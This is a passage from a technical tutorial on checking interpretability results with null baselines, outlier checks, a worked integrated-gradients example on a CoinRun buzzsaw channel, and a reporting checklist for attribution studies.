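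The activations there varied in only about 14.7 effective dimensions. A random direction in such a space typically scores about √(3/14.7), or 0.45. With 1,000 effective dimensions, it would score about 0.05.

The null can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so random directions with matched variance nearly all pointed along it. This raised the null's 95th percentile to 0.92, which almost nothing could exceed. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance usually helps.

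An outlier dimension at one token position may not affect measurements at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension held 32% of the variance at the tokens containing the request. At the decision token, rescaling changed the null only from 0.148 to 0.114, so the outlier had little effect on that measurement. Analysts therefore have to check for outliers at the position they are measuring.

Without a null comparison, an intervention can also appear more specific than it is. In one experiment, pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. A later test compared that direction with 20 random directions of the same length. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while the random directions reversed many of the decisions that were close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

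A saturated output causes a different problem. When Llama already refused nearly every request, replacing its internal activations changed the refusal measure in no consistent direction. The same replacement consistently shifted a second output, a moral judgment, so the intervention was working. These examples all come from one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson established each failure on only one or two models.

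### A worked example: the buzzsaw and its neighbour

Suppose integrated gradients with ten steps give the CoinRun buzzsaw channel an attribution of −6 percentage points at position A and +2 at a neighbouring position B. The table lists tests for four explanations of the positive sign at B.

| Explanation | What to compute | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Attributions with 1,000 steps | None | B falls from +2 to about zero |
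| Path artefact | Attributions with 1,000 steps | Set B to zero | B stays at +2, but the value barely changes |
| Cancellation | Attributions with 1,000 steps | Set A, B and then both to zero | The value rises by 6, falls by 2 and rises by 4 |
| Correlation | Correlation between A and B over thousands of frames | Retrain on buzzsaws of varied shapes to weaken the correlation | The correlation is strong, and the opposite signs disappear after retraining |

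Any check on the sum of the attributions needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reblitz-Richardson describes a decomposition whose parts added up to 3.05 times the true total but passed a check that only required this ratio to be at least 0.90.

Exact removals measure the effect directly, so this test doesn't need gradient estimates or the second-order score that flags unreliable ones. The frame's value should be well below its maximum so that it can rise when A is removed. As a null, the analyst can remove other active position–channel pairs with similar activations. If many of those removals also lower the value by about two points, the effect at B is not specific to buzzsaws. As a positive control, making the buzzsaw invisible in the game should reduce the activation at A and raise the value.

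The two positions interact if removing both changes the value by an amount other than the sum of their separate effects. *DECAF* (You, 2026) offers a way to examine what happens along the path. It compares two versions of an input that differ in one factor, revealing both gradually from the same uninformative state. For the buzzsaw, one version would include the activation at B and the other would set it to zero. In both versions, all the other activations would rise together from zero to their final values.

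At each stage, the analyst records the value with B minus the value without it. If the final difference is large enough to matter, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all the earlier ones count as fragility. Differences of +1, +2, +2 and +2 average 1.75, all of which counts as evidence for a real positive effect. Differences of +1, +3, +2 and 0 average 1.5, all of which counts as fragility and would suggest a path artefact.

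A test of the method on 72 image classifiers used cases where the total response was nearly the same but the behaviour differed. The largest of the three components matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total alone. However, the components depend on how the inputs are revealed and on the threshold below which a difference counts as negligible, and detecting fragility does not reveal its cause.

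Cancellation and correlation can both be present, because cancellation describes what the network does on this frame, while correlation is a possible reason why training produced opposite weights. An analyst can test the correlation explanation by comparing signs between retrained agents. Averaging the attributions instead could hide a reversal. If the opposite signs persist, B may be suppressing false alarms. If so, A and B should also be active together, with opposing effects, on mottled backgrounds without a buzzsaw.

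To test whether the positive sign instead reflects progress past the buzzsaw, the analyst can edit the game to place the same buzzsaw first ahead of the agent and then behind it.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. One of their example reports, for an image classifier, lists 200 integration steps and an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. They also advise researchers to match the outputs, features and baselines of two methods, and to measure each method's numerical error, before reporting that the methods disagree. The list below condenses their items and adds the test's own baseline and controls.

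- The model, the input, the exact output and what counts as a feature.
- The baseline, the treatment of absent features and any processing of the displayed map.
- The path or sampling scheme, the number of steps or samples, any random seeds and the measured numerical error.
- Which mathematical properties the method satisfies, such as completeness, and which it does not.
- Whether the attributions change when the network's weights or training labels are randomised.
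- At least one test of faithfulness and one of stability, with the test's baseline, positive control and null.
- Known problems that may apply, such as correlated features or a saturated output.
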